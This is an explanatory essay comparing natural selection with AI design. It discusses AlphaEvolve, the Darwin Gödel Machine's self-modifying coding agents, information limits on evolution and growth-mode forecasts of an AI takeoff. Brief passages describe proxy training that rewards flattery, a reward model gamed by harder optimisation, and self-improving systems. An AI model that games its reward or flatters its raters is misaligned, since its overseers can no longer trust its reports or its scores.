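Evolution and the human brain meet all three conditions. For example, a person can answer a hard question without any further natural selection.

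Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with the code that programmers write to set up and train a network. Training then corresponds to lifetime learning, and the trained network's behaviour to how an adult thinks and acts. Programmers take the role that evolution played in producing the genome, so he calls the process "intelligent design, not evolution".

Byrnes argues partly from precedent. People who wanted flapping machines studied wings and aerodynamics instead of breeding machines over many generations. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves. He thinks this makes sense because automated search works best for algorithms that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier is a good candidate because it has to capture many details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm may take weeks to run and rests on a few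 general principles, so it is a poor candidate.

Slow testing limits how much information selection can supply. Suppose it takes a month to test how well a candidate learning algorithm learns. Ten years then allows 120 rounds of testing. Selecting the best of 1,000 candidates in each round supplies at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, so the whole decade supplies at most about 1,200 bits, as much as 150 characters of plain text. This could tune a learning algorithm that people had already designed, but it would not go far towards designing one from scratch.

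Byrnes also considers a model that knows a great deal when it starts running and can keep learning without limit. Its programmers would already have one way to build knowledge, such as gradient descent, and the trained model would need a second way of its own. Training might not reward the second method, because a model that already knows a biology textbook's contents can pass a quiz without learning anything from the book. This problem did not arise in evolution because the genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so brains had to learn. Byrnes thinks it would be easier for developers to keep the original training method running while people use the system.

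Finally, Byrnes expects an algorithm hidden inside a neural network to run slower than one written by programmers who understood it, possibly by orders of magnitude. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). If the hidden algorithm has to sort a list, training must build a sorting procedure out of matrix multiplications, even though the computer has much faster ways to sort. Programmers could use those faster methods directly.

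Readers of Byrnes's essay replied that machine learning differs from flight because it already relies on enormous automated searches. They also questioned his claim about who invents learning algorithms. In 2021, John Co-Reyes and colleagues published an automated search that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard way to learn from delayed rewards. Byrnes answered that the researchers had deliberately included this method among the possibilities and had written most of the surrounding program themselves. One reply about efficiency was that developers can choose a network design that suits their hardware, which should keep the slowdown well below tenfold.

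The most important reply is that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could read an article and then answer questions about it, which seems to meet Byrnes's description of a learning algorithm. This ability to use new information in the prompt is called in-context learning, and gradient descent produced it without anyone programming it directly. Byrnes acknowledged in an update that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but did not think this kind of learning would be enough for AGI.

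Language models have since come closer to the case he considered unlikely. They start with a great deal of knowledge and can work through new problems without changing their weights. Byrnes conceded that if such a model became an AGI, the evolution analogy might be acceptable. People still design the architecture and the training method, so his comparison of the genome with code remains useful for those parts.

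### Karpathy's comparison

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the internet.

Karpathy's example was a zebra, which can run after its mother within minutes of birth because evolution supplied most of what it needs to do so. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they use pretraining to give a model a good starting point for learning by other methods. Karpathy did not expect the result to resemble an animal. He called language models "ghosts" because they begin by imitating what people have written.

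The difference could affect AI systems' goals as well as their abilities. In *The space of minds* (2025), Karpathy attributes animals' drive for self-preservation to the pressures that shaped them. *The Selfish Machine* argues that aliens shaped by natural selection might plausibly share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power. Optimists about AI reply that the analogy fails on this point. However, a system trained on human writing could imitate human vices without having evolved them.

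Patel objected that evolution has to pass everything through the genome, which is too small to store a brain's connections. Evolution therefore seems to supply an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. The version of Meta's Llama 3 that he mentioned has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 180 times the capacity of the human genome.

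Karpathy replied that pretraining gives a model knowledge and also builds the internal machinery for in-context learning and problem-solving. He suspected that models rely too much on their knowledge and hoped researchers could remove some of it, leaving a "cognitive core". That would make pretraining more like evolution, whose instructions had to fit into a short genome.

Pretraining looks unlike either evolution or childhood in the amount of data it uses. Patel said that Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who read or heard 30,000 words a day for twenty years would encounter about 220 million words, tens of thousands of times fewer. In-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt, needs far less text, so it matches lifetime learning better in this respect. But it does not change the model's weights, so what the model learns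 normally lasts only while the text is available to it.

Karpathy also claimed that people hardly use reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) for intellectual tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because assuming that people do use it helps him predict their behaviour. If Mowshowitz is right, the later stages of AI training, which often use reinforcement learning, resemble human learning more than Karpathy allows.

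### Targeting

Natural selection favours intelligence only where it leads to more offspring on balance, and brains use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Suppose a mutation improves an animal's memory, but the extra energy it needs reduces the animal's expected offspring by 2 per cent. If better memory helps the animal find enough food to have 3 per cent more offspring, the mutation will tend to spread. Where food is easy to find, the benefit might be only 1 per cent, and the mutation will then tend to disappear, even though it improves memory just as much.

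Engineers can test several networks on reasoning problems and keep the best one, even if it uses the most electricity. They can also copy a useful component from one design into another, which rarely happens between animal species. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. Octopus eyes have no such blind spot, but vertebrates cannot copy the octopus design. Natural selection cannot rebuild the vertebrate eye from scratch either, because each generation has to survive with the eyes it has.

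Evolution reuses some working parts. As *evolution is dumb and slow right* points out, bacteria can take in DNA that has already worked in other bacteria. Sexual reproduction also brings together useful variants from different ancestors. But engineers have far more freedom to combine distant designs, and they can discard a design that worked well if they think another approach has more potential.

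The advantage of targeting depends on whether engineers can measure what they want. Training usually minimises a loss, a number that measures error, and developers often choose between models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Both are proxies for more general abilities. A language model can have a low loss because it predicts text well, yet still state falsehoods confidently. Developers can also improve a model's benchmark score without making it much more useful.

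In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) argues that such failures are inherent in optimising proxies. People who rate a model's answers tend to prefer confident agreement to honest uncertainty, so training on their ratings can reward flattery. Zare cites a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained language models against an artificial judge that stood in for human preferences. As they optimised harder, the judge's scores kept rising while a separate measure of the true objective began to fall.

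Zare proposes replacing training goals with an artificial environment in which programs mutate blindly and compete for computing resources. Evolution produced intelligence without an objective function, and Zare argues that programs cannot cheat on a human goal if nobody gives them one. But without a training goal, nothing directs the search towards the abilities people want, and engineers lose most of their advantage over natural selection. Zare's own examples include Tierra, a computer world in which parasites evolved among competing programs. A parasite may be very good at surviving without being able to do anything useful for its programmers.

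### One search problem, three methods

Engineers also have better ways to search than blind mutation. Suppose a machine has 100 dials, each ten clicks from its correct setting. The odd-numbered dials are too high and the even-numbered ones are too low, but the searcher does not know this. The machine shows only the total error, which is the sum of the squared distances. It starts at

100 × 10² = 10,000.

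In blind mutation, the searcher turns a random dial one click in a random direction and keeps the change if the error falls. Reaching zero error takes 1,000 successful turns. Half the early attempts go the wrong way, and many later ones turn dials that are already correct, so the search takes about 4,000 trials on average.

**Gradient descent.** The searcher calculates how quickly the error changes as each dial turns. If a dial is d clicks too high, this slope is 2d. Moving every dial against its slope by a quarter of the slope's size halves all the distances from the correct settings at once. Over five rounds, they fall from 10 clicks to 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and 0.3125, so rounding each dial to the nearest click gives the correct settings.

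**Reasoning.** A designer turns dial 1 down by one click, and the error falls by 19. Because 10² − 9² = 19, she knows the dial was ten clicks too high. She turns dial 2 down by one click, and the error rises by 21. Because 11² − 10² = 21, she knows that dial was ten clicks too low. Dials 3 and 4 repeat the pattern, so she guesses that it continues and corrects all 100 dials. Her fifth test shows an error of zero.

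With 1,000 dials, blind mutation would need about 47,000 trials, while gradient descent would still need five rounds and the designer could still succeed with five tests. A real population would do better than this version of blind mutation because it tests many mutations at once and can combine successful ones.

The faster methods need more information. To use gradient descent, the searcher must know how the error depends on every dial. If she had no formula for this, she would have to measure each slope separately. The designer's shortcut works only because the faults have a pattern she can recognise. Without one, she would need about 100 tests to find every fault. If the machine showed only "right" or "wrong", small changes would not guide blind mutation or gradient descent, and only an informed guess could succeed quickly.

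Large neural networks have billions of adjustable parameters, and nobody knows a simple rule for setting them. Developers therefore set the parameters by gradient descent and use their own reasoning to design the architecture. Natural selection involves neither gradient descent nor reasoning, although it produced brains that can reason.

### Letting language models propose the mutations

Developers can also combine reasoning with selection. In 2019, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would automatically search for better network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments. He offered this as an alternative to researchers inventing every component of general intelligence and then working out how to combine them. He cited evolution as a precedent because it was a simple process that eventually produced general intelligence.

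Evolving computer programs is difficult partly because most random changes to working code break it. Language models trained on code can suggest changes that are more likely to make sense. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early system, Evolution through Large Models, that used language models as "intelligent mutation operators". Selection still determines which changes are kept, but the model's training on code guides the variation.

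Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works in this way. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the process:

1. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that scores each version.
2. The system chooses an earlier program and gives it to a language model, along with other successful programs and their scores.
3. The language model proposes a change to the code.
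4. The system runs and scores the new program.
5. Promising programs go into a database, and the process repeats.

AlphaEvolve's experiments used two Gemini models, a faster one for many suggestions and a more capable one for occasional, better suggestions. An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, needed millions of suggestions and got no benefit from larger language models. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands, could change hundreds of lines of code instead of 10 to 20, and performed better with better models. The two systems differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that more intelligent variation can greatly reduce the number of trials needed.

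AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The ordinary method uses 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement for complex matrices of this size in 56 years.

Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because they can be divided into blocks and the method applied repeatedly. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, six levels of division reduce the number of multiplications from 49⁶ to 48⁶, or by about 12 per cent. But a program that uses fewer multiplications is not necessarily faster, since it may need to do more additions or move more data. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that works in a more general setting, with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, but does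 not report a measured improvement in running time.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it for about 20 per cent. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres and sped up the training of the language model behind AlphaEvolve. This speed-up is a limited case of an AI system helping to produce its successor.

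*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using AlphaEvolve mainly to evolve programs that search for answers, rather than the answers themselves. Running a language model takes a lot of computation, but once it has written a good search program, that program can run many times with little computation. This is a small example of one search process building a faster one.

Later work has used AlphaEvolve on a related problem, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations when n is very large, and mathematicians try to lower the proven upper limit on ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowers it to 2.371177. The gain is tiny but comparable to most improvements since 1990, when the limit was 2.376. AlphaEvolve helped design a better way to solve an optimisation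 problem that human mathematicians had already formulated. The researchers think larger improvements will probably need new mathematical ideas.

Other systems change the information the language model can use. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) adds a search of the scientific literature and reports clear improvements over evolving programs alone. The search extends the advantage of reasoning over blind mutation by letting the system use what people have already discovered about a problem.

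### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve a problem, while the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 as an AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

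Their system starts with a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. The experimenters kept the language model fixed and let the agent change the code around it, including its tools and instructions. In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent looks at records of its own attempts at coding tasks, suggests an improvement and adds it to a copy of its code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

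Zhang and colleagues ran this process for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot tests programming in several languages. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to modify themselves. They also used it for the SWE-bench tasks, but used OpenAI's o3-mini for Polyglot. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, including tests with different models and benchmarks after the evolution had finished:

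| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used during evolution | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, after switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, after switching to o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

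The fall from 38.0% to 30.7% on Polyglot shows why the top-scoring agent should be tested on more tasks. With only 50 tasks, chance can easily move a score by 7 percentage points, and the best of many agents was probably lucky. The improvements on other benchmarks and with other language models are better evidence that the evolved agents had become more capable.

The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, make more precise edits, and try a task several times before choosing the best answer. These are useful engineering changes, but they don't change the language model's own abilities.

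To find out which parts of the process mattered, Zhang and colleagues compared it with two simpler versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in the evolved agents did not help with later changes, and progress soon slowed. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made further progress harder. The full system did better than both on each benchmark. Its best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored worse than their own parents, which suggests that keeping less successful versions can lead to better ones later.

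The archive gives the process something like the variety in a biological population. But each parent agent studies its failures and tries to correct them, so the changes are not random mutations. Unlike an animal, a parent agent can also write what it learns from a task directly into its offspring's code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent better at coding will be better at improving itself. This is plausible because self-modification is a coding task, but the two abilities can differ. An agent may score well using methods that are hard to build on, while a lower-scoring agent has more successful descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system, addresses this mismatch. The later system guides its search with a measure based on a clade (an agent and its descendants), as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic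 Systems* (2026) explains.

Becoming better at coding helps an agent rewrite itself, but becoming better at another task, such as writing poetry, might not. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this limitation with agents that can also change the procedure they use to make improvements. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits this approach with gains across different domains. The approach is a closer match for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their ability to make further improvements, but gains in several domains do not show that each improvement makes the next one easier.

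### What people still supplied

People chose the goal in each of these systems. An AlphaEvolve user must choose a problem worth solving and provide a working program to start from. Zhang and colleagues chose coding as the ability the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents would improve. They also set the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which the system could not change.

People also provided the tests. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to judge qualities such as simplicity, but it depends on automatic scoring, so Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that require manual experiments. Such systems are therefore most useful where a computer can check an answer much more easily than it can find one.

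Finally, people supplied the language model that proposes the changes. AlphaEvolve can search for a new solution without further training its models (*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, 2026), but it relies on what those models have already learned. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the code used to train its language model, but Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because training such models takes so much computing. Even without that training, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

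## How much faster is design than natural selection?

The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to complete 80 rounds of modification and testing. In a species with 20-year generations, 80 rounds of natural selection take 1,600 years. Selection works only through differences in reproduction, so one variant can't gain on another until organisms grow up and breed.

Each round of selection also yields very little information. When a hare freezes to death, the only effect on the next generation is that the hare's genes become slightly rarer. Nothing records that the hare died of cold rather than hunger, or that slightly thicker fur would have saved it. Chance also eliminates many useful mutations. A new mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population, because the first few carriers may die for unrelated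 reasons.

### How much information selection can gain

One bit is the information needed to halve a set of possibilities. In a 2007 essay, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky uses this to explain an upper limit on the information selection can supply. If a pair of animals has 16 young and only two survive to breed, selection keeps one in eight, which supplies at most log₂(8), or 3 bits. With four young, the limit is 1 bit. The whole gene pool shares that amount, so selection for better eyesight leaves less for resistance to disease.

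The geneticist Motoo Kimura had estimated the actual rate decades earlier, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured genetic information by how unlikely a result would be by chance. Suppose one animal in 1,024 carries a variant. Without selection, the variant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of eventually taking over the population. If selection makes it take over, the population has gained log₂(1,024) = 10 bits.

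The rate depends on how much reproduction differs. Let p be the variant's share of the population and s its advantage in growth rate. The average growth rate then falls short of the best variant's by s(1 − p), a shortfall that Kimura called the substitutional load, Lₑ. The variant's share also grows at a relative rate of s(1 − p), so the natural logarithm of p rises by Lₑ per generation. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits:

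H = Lₑ / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Lₑ bits per generation.

Kimura put Lₑ at 0.199, which means the best variants leave about 22 per cent more offspring than the average. This gives H ≈ 0.29 bits per generation, so the 10-bit takeover would take about 34 generations even if all of a species' selection went towards it. He estimated that animals had accumulated about 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. That is about 12.5 megabytes, or less than 2 per cent of what the human genome could hold.

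The figure of 0.29 is uncertain because it depends on two assumptions. In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, Kimura (1960) derived the load from the hypothesis that mutation rates and the dominance of harmful genes evolve to minimise the total damage to fitness. He also assumed that evolution at its standard pace replaces one gene every 300 generations.

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay published a model that gives a far higher rate for sexual species. A genome has G positions, each either good (1) or bad (0), and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and only the fitter half breeds. Without sex, all new variation comes from mutation. Once most positions are good, random mutations break more of them than they repair, and the population gains at most about 1 bit per generation. With sex, each child receives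 a new mixture of its parents' genes, which can combine good positions from different families. The population can then gain on the order of √G bits per generation. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the same contrast between sexual and asexual reproduction.

Suppose a genome has G = 10^8 positions, each good or bad at random to start. The average genome then has 50 million good positions, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 4,000 positions. Sexual mixing then restores much of the variation, so selection can do the same again. The sexual population could fix the 50 million bad positions in tens of thousands of generations, compared with 50 million generations at a rate of one position per generation.

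MacKay's gains can be worth fewer bits on Kimura's measure. About one random genome in five has 4,000 more good positions than the average, so the first round gains only about 2 bits on Kimura's measure. Later gains are much harder to get by chance, and once three quarters of the positions are good, a round can gain thousands of bits on either measure.

The model assumes, for convenience, that each position contributes to fitness independently of the others, that selection ranks the animals perfectly, with no bad luck, and that the environment never changes which positions are good. It also requires the population to keep enough variation for sex to mix.

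Robert Worden, who in 1995 had derived a limit close to Kimura's, rejects the first assumption. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), he argues that whether a protein folds properly depends on its whole sequence, and that a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one of its enzymes fails. On his account, a species in which each pair has N offspring can gain no more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, with or without sex.

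The enzyme example is less damaging to MacKay's model than Worden suggests. If each faulty enzyme multiplies fitness by, say, 0.99, the animals with the fewest faults are still the fittest, and the model needs only the ranking. Interactions matter more when a change that helps in one genome does harm in another. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe two extreme cases for a genome of 5 million positions, each with four possible DNA letters. If positions do not interact, selection changes about three quarters of them and reaches the best possible genome. If every position affects every other, evolution stops after about 17 changes, with almost the whole genome still random, because any further single change would reduce fitness. Real organisms are between these extremes.

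In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) give a more recent proof that allows for interactions. They show that the information gained per generation cannot exceed the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies within the population, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. They explain that Kimura's and Worden's limits were so strict because those limits ignored chance. Weak selection on many genes can be much more efficient than strong selection on a few. For 10,000 animals with modest differences in fitness, the new limit could be thousands of bits, though no species necessarily comes close to it.

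The speed of natural selection is hard to settle with a simple argument, as Yudkowsky found. His 2007 essay used the 1-bit limit to calculate that selection could maintain at most 25 megabytes of meaningful human DNA. He then simulated a sexual population to check this, and the results did not match his calculation. He added a note withdrawing the calculation, but still thought that the observed pace of evolution fits a gain of around 1 bit per generation.

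The dispute affects how much selection could have added to the design of the human brain. Two million years contain about 100,000 human generations, so at 1 bit per generation, selection could have added at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. Worden concludes that the human brain must contain very little new design information compared with what mammals already had. At MacKay's rate, the limit would be ten thousand times higher and would hardly constrain the brain's evolution. But even 10,000 bits per 20-year generation is less than 1.5 bits a day.

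### Why brains are faster

An engineer who reads a three-digit gauge can get up to about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000) in a second, and she knows what the gauge measures. If a bridge fails a test, she can look for the part that broke and strengthen it, while natural selection would need many bridges that happened to differ in that part.

In his 2008 dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky considers how surprising this advantage would have been. Two observers have watched the universe up to the appearance of humans but have never seen an intelligence. Believer thinks that brains with language will design complex machines about a thousand times faster than evolution. Skeptic expects an advantage of 50 per cent at most. He argues that evolution has needed millions of years of testing, and that the hominids' hand axes are much less impressive than a dividing cell. He also asks how brains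 could build anything without ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins.

When Skeptic demands one reason why brains should be so fast, Believer answers, "Abstraction." A brain can test a few possibilities and learn something about many others it has not tried. This requires only that the possibilities have something in common, or in Believer's words, that the "search space is compressible", though Skeptic takes it for a claim of clairvoyance.

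For example, the load that a rectangular wooden beam can bear is proportional to its width multiplied by the square of its depth. With 100 possible widths and 100 possible depths, there are 10,000 beams to compare. An engineer can break a few of them to check the rule and find the constant for that kind of wood, then predict the strength of the rest without breaking thousands more. The rule fails for very deep, thin beams, which buckle sideways first.

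Natural selection also benefits from regularities, but less than design does. Because bodies grow by reusable rules, one mutation can lengthen both hind legs. But selection has no mechanism for inferring that a rule that worked for legs should also work for wings.

Even Believer's boldest prediction is too cautious. He says that in a billion years, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in a decade. A modern car has about 30,000 parts, and manufacturers design one in a few years.

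The dialogue is persuasive partly because readers already know the outcome. When a commenter asked how it was more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky replied, "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He said he wanted to counter absurdity bias, the tendency to dismiss an outcome because it sounds ridiculous, and that he had chosen the analogy using knowledge it does not contain. Another commenter pointed out that the analogy shows that radical change is possible, but not how probable it is. This seems right, because Skeptic's reasoning would have failed before the first humans, but similar reasoning would have been correct at almost every other time in the history of life.

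### Why there is no single ratio

How much faster human design is than natural selection depends on the task and on when you start counting. In 1994, the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated that a patch of light-sensitive cells could evolve into an eye with a lens in fewer than 400,000 generations, or fewer than 400,000 years if a generation lasts a year. An optical engineer with modern software might design a comparable lens in a week, about 20 million times faster. But she relies on some 400 years of optical science, and counting those years reduces the ratio to about 1,000. The tasks also differ, because her lens does not grow from an egg or repair itself.

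Natural selection is sometimes faster than design. In a 2016 experiment, Michael Baym and colleagues let bacteria spread across a giant dish with bands of increasingly concentrated antibiotic. Within about two weeks, the bacteria had evolved resistance to doses far above what they could survive at first. People usually need more than ten years to develop a new antibiotic and bring it to market. Bacteria can divide about every 20 minutes and exist in enormous numbers, so selection can act on a great many mutations in a short time.

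### Faster parts

The components of cells, brains and computers work at very different speeds:

| Event | Typical time |
|---|---|
| A cell switches on a gene and makes the protein | tens of minutes or longer |
| A neuron fires a pulse | about a thousandth of a second |
| A processor running at 3 gigahertz completes one cycle | a third of a billionth of a second |
| A transistor switches | a few trillionths of a second |

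A neuron's pulse is roughly a million times faster than gene expression, and a processor's cycle is about 3 million times faster than a neuron's pulse. Someone might conclude that because brains out-design evolution by a huge factor, computers will out-design brains by a similar factor.

But evolution is slow because animals take so long to reproduce, not because of the speed of gene expression. As Skeptic points out in the dialogue, some chemical interactions in cells take only nanoseconds, and speeding up that chemistry would not make animals reproduce much sooner. Fast neurons also don't lead to invention by themselves, since animals had them for more than 500 million years before any species designed a machine.

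The history of computers is similar. Desktop processors passed 3 gigahertz in 2002, and the chips that run today's AI systems have no higher clock speeds. The systems improved because developers used better algorithms, more data and many more processors in parallel. One step of thought can also take a very large number of hardware operations. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion to produce one token. Such models often write tens or hundreds of times faster than a person types, but not millions of times.

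Even if a machine did think a million times faster, invention as a whole might not speed up by anything like as much. Suppose a fraction f of a project's time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k).

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If a ten-year project involves eight years of thinking and two years of building and testing, then f = 0.8. Making the thinking a million times faster cuts the project to just over two years, a fivefold gain. Faster thinkers might also find ways to do less building and testing, but that gain would come from better methods, and the speed of the parts does not determine its size.

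### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, looks for a trend in the whole history of life and technology rather than comparing components. He argues that evolution, biological or technological, speeds up because each stage uses the more capable methods that the previous stage produced. He adds that a process attracts more resources as it becomes more effective, and that when one method reaches its limits, a new one takes over. His example is computing, which moved from mechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

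Kurzweil's milestones come closer together over time. The first cells and other early steps took billions of years, and the major changes of the Cambrian took tens of millions. Humanoids developed over millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* over hundreds of thousands. Fire, sharp edges and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by the year 1000 a major change in technology took only a century or two. In 2001, Kurzweil thought such changes took only a few years and that the rate of progress was doubling every decade.

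Kurzweil concluded that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The total appears to count each decade at the rate reached by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The difference hardly matters to his argument, but neither figure can be checked, because nobody has a unit of progress that applies to both cells and websites. He also expected a century's worth of progress in the first 25 years, which are now over, but there is no agreed way to measure whether it happened.

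A more serious objection is that people know more about recent events and see finer differences between them, which affects their choice of milestones. Kurzweil mentions the World Wide Web as a recent change, but someone looking back from a million years in the future might merge it with writing and printing into a single step. A list that becomes more detailed towards the present will show acceleration even if the pace of change is steady. Someone writing in 1800 could have made a similar list, with the steam engine and the spinning machine near the end, and found that history was accelerating towards 1800.

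Whether evolution appears to accelerate can depend on which milestones are chosen. The five popular candidates for hard steps in evolution are spaced fairly evenly by the dates that Mills and colleagues used, so they show no steady acceleration over billions of years. Technology has changed faster in recent centuries than in the Stone Age, but this does not show that one law covers both biology and technology.

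### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist whose lock-picking example illustrated the hard-steps model, uses something easier to define than progress. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fits curves to estimates of world economic output over the past two million years. He finds three main periods, or modes, each with its own typical doubling time:

| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
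|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If a new growth mode outpaced industry by a similar factor, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson says the pattern only weakly suggests such a change within the next century, and he has since argued that machine intelligence is the most plausible cause. He also extends the series backwards, using the size of the largest animal brains in place of output. Brain size doubled roughly every 34 million years before humans appeared, about 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy grew.

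The economic data contain only two speed-ups, or three if animal brain size is included. Two are too few to establish whether there will be more, or whether later ones would follow the same pattern. Adding brain size helps less than it seems to, because brain size and economic output are different kinds of quantity.

The prediction is also sensitive to the doubling time chosen for industry. Hanson uses 6.3 years, which industry approaches in his model but the world economy has never sustained. At 3 per cent growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years, and the speed-up from farming to industry is then about 39 times instead of 144. If the next speed-up is between 39 and 246 times, the next mode would have a doubling time of between five weeks and seven months, rather than the predicted two weeks or so.

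Estimates of output in the distant past are rough because they rely mainly on guesses about population. The data can also be explained without a sequence of separate modes. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fits a single curve to a similar history, in which growth speeds up continuously as a larger economy produces more new ideas. His model has no jumps from which to calculate the next one.

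Hanson's series also does not measure how fast a designer works. People's brains changed little between hunting and farming, and even less between farming and industry, so the more than hundredfold increase in growth each time did not come from a more intelligent kind of designer. The series may show how much new technology and new ways of organising work can achieve, but it contains no case of one kind of mind replacing another.

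The only comparable earlier change was from natural selection to human designers, who could test ideas in their heads. AI systems have to outpace people who can already do this, so the speed of human design relative to natural selection is no basis for estimating how much faster machines might design than people. Measuring that difference requires timing people and machines on the same work.

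## Does the step from apes to humans predict a sudden takeoff?

The best-known evolutionary argument for a sudden takeoff compares humans with their closest living relatives. The human and chimpanzee lines split about 6 million years ago, which is recent in the history of animals. Since then humans have learned to farm, written books and landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees live in shrinking forests whose future depends on human decisions. Yet the two species' brains have almost the same parts. If a small change in brain design produced such a large change in power, a small improvement in an AI system might also make it much more powerful.

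Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor, and both have been evolving ever since. In the argument, chimpanzees stand in for that ancestor, which probably had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's.

### Ape brains and human brains

A chimpanzee's brain is roughly 400 cubic centimetres and a human's is about 1,350, a little over three times as large. The human brain also has about three times as many neurons, 86 billion compared with about 28 billion.

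The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues obtained the figure for humans by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples. In 2009 they concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh more than 35 kilograms. Neurons stay about the same size in larger primate brains, so a typical primate brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 1.2 kilograms, close to the weight of a human brain. The figure for chimpanzees comes from applying the same primate rule to the size of their brains.

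This fits the claim that evolution changed little, but neuron counts don't measure how the neurons connect. A higher count also doesn't always mean greater intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and the elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

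### Yudkowsky's argument from hominid evolution

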